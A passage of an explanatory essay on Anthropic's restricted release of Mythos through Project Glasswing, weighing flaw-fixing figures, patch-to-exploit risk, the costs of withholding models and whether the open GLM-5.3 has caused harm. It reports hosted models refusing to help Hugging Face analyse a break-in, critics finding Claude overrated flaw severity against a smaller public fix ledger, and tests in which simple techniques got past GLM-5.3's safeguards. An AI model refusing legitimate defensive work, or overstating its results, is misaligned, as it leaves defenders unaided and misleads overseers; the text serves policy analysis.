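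The main shortage was of people to check and fix flaws. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those, so false reports weren't the main obstacle. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. By contrast, companies working on their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer maintainers would probably have gained more from money and extra staff than from another few months of restricted access to Mythos. Anthropic has partnered with a project of the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers process the reports.

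Critics doubt some of the numbers. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity also found just 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger when Anthropic's headline count was 421. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not release in detail. If Claude overrates the severity of flaws, the programme prevented less harm than its totals suggest, but the unfixed flaws are also less dangerous than Claude's ratings imply.

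### When a fix helps the attacker

A fix protects only the people who install it. Anthropic warns that its count of fixed flaws doesn't show how many users have installed the updates, and it gives no figure for that. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test an update first, in case it crashes something, and may need to shut systems down to install it.

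Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In open-source software, the corrected code can be public before users receive the update. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks during this interval. Anthropic had earlier found that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. Turning fixes into exploits used to require scarce experts.

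A defender-first window can also create some danger. Once a partner's fix for a flaw is public, attackers can use it to work out what the flaw was, and since August they have had GLM-5.3 to help them. An organisation that updates within a day gains from every fix, but a hospital that updates twice a year might be worse off for a while than if nobody had found the flaw. Anthropic advises developers to ship fixes faster and organisations to spend less time testing them. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any single fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

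The number of flaws fixed is therefore a poor measure of what a delay achieved. A better measure would be the share of users who installed each fix before attackers could exploit the flaw, but that figure isn't public for Glasswing.

### What withholding costs

Defenders whom the developer doesn't choose have to work without the model. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when hosted models refused to help it analyse a break-in at the company because of their safeguards. It had to use GLM-5.2 instead, which it ran on its own machines, and this also kept the evidence away from outside companies. The hosted models were already on sale, so the obstacle wasn't a pledge. As Commey points out, Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time defenders lose to them.

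Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run privately in case those safeguards get in the way. Commey suggests that developers could instead offer an emergency mode, with tamper-evident logs, to responders whose identity they have checked. Anthropic has a programme that lifts some restrictions on its public models for security professionals. It helps people who apply before an attack, but probably not those who discover during one that they need it.

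Maintainers outside Glasswing received some of Mythos's findings, but on Anthropic's schedule. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet reported many flaws it knows are real, because it lacks the capacity. The company therefore has a private list of weaknesses in software that much of the internet uses, and that list would be valuable to a thief or a less scrupulous owner.

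Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing the concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). When a model is restricted, one company decides which banks, governments and software makers get better protection, and its partners may gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Toner adds that a permanent restriction would need increasingly intrusive enforcement as the capability became cheaper.

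Commercial motives are hard to separate from safety. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue, its data on how people use the model and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A developer may therefore withhold more than is good for society. It may also release too much, since releasing weights can undercut a rival's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wants more open American models, and Nvidia would sell chips to many of the people running them. Withholding Mythos from general sale cost Anthropic revenue in the short term, which is some evidence of a sincere motive, but the announcement was also good publicity.

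### Whether GLM-5.3 has caused serious harm

The value of the delay depends on how much damage attackers do once they have the capability. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues warned that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They acknowledged that the model could also help defenders.

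A week later, Nathan Lambert of Interconnects replied that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been out for more than a month. He argued that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks in that case, but not disasters on a new scale.

The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used. If they could identify it in one serious attack out of twenty, there would be a 60% chance that ten serious attacks with GLM-5.3 led to no public attribution. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, break into a company and get caught. The absence of widespread failures in essential services does count against the most alarming predictions, because such failures would have been obvious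 whatever model caused them.

A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included flaws in GitLab, a platform for software developers, and in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. At the end of the month, Lambert (2026) revisited his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and largely stood by it, but he admitted to being nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive changes the software industry now faces. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Someone with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

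The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because a disclosure is a report of a flaw so that developers can fix it, not evidence that anyone has exploited it. Reports of hacks also rose, but Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far affected only those who run large digital products, though this could change. He also mentioned a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but considered that industry a poor indicator because thieves have been robbing it for years. None of this shows that attackers used GLM-5.3.

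If Lambert is right that an open Mythos in April would have brought more attacks but no catastrophe, Anthropic's restriction spared people some months of those extra attacks. That is worth something, but much less than the company implied in its warnings.
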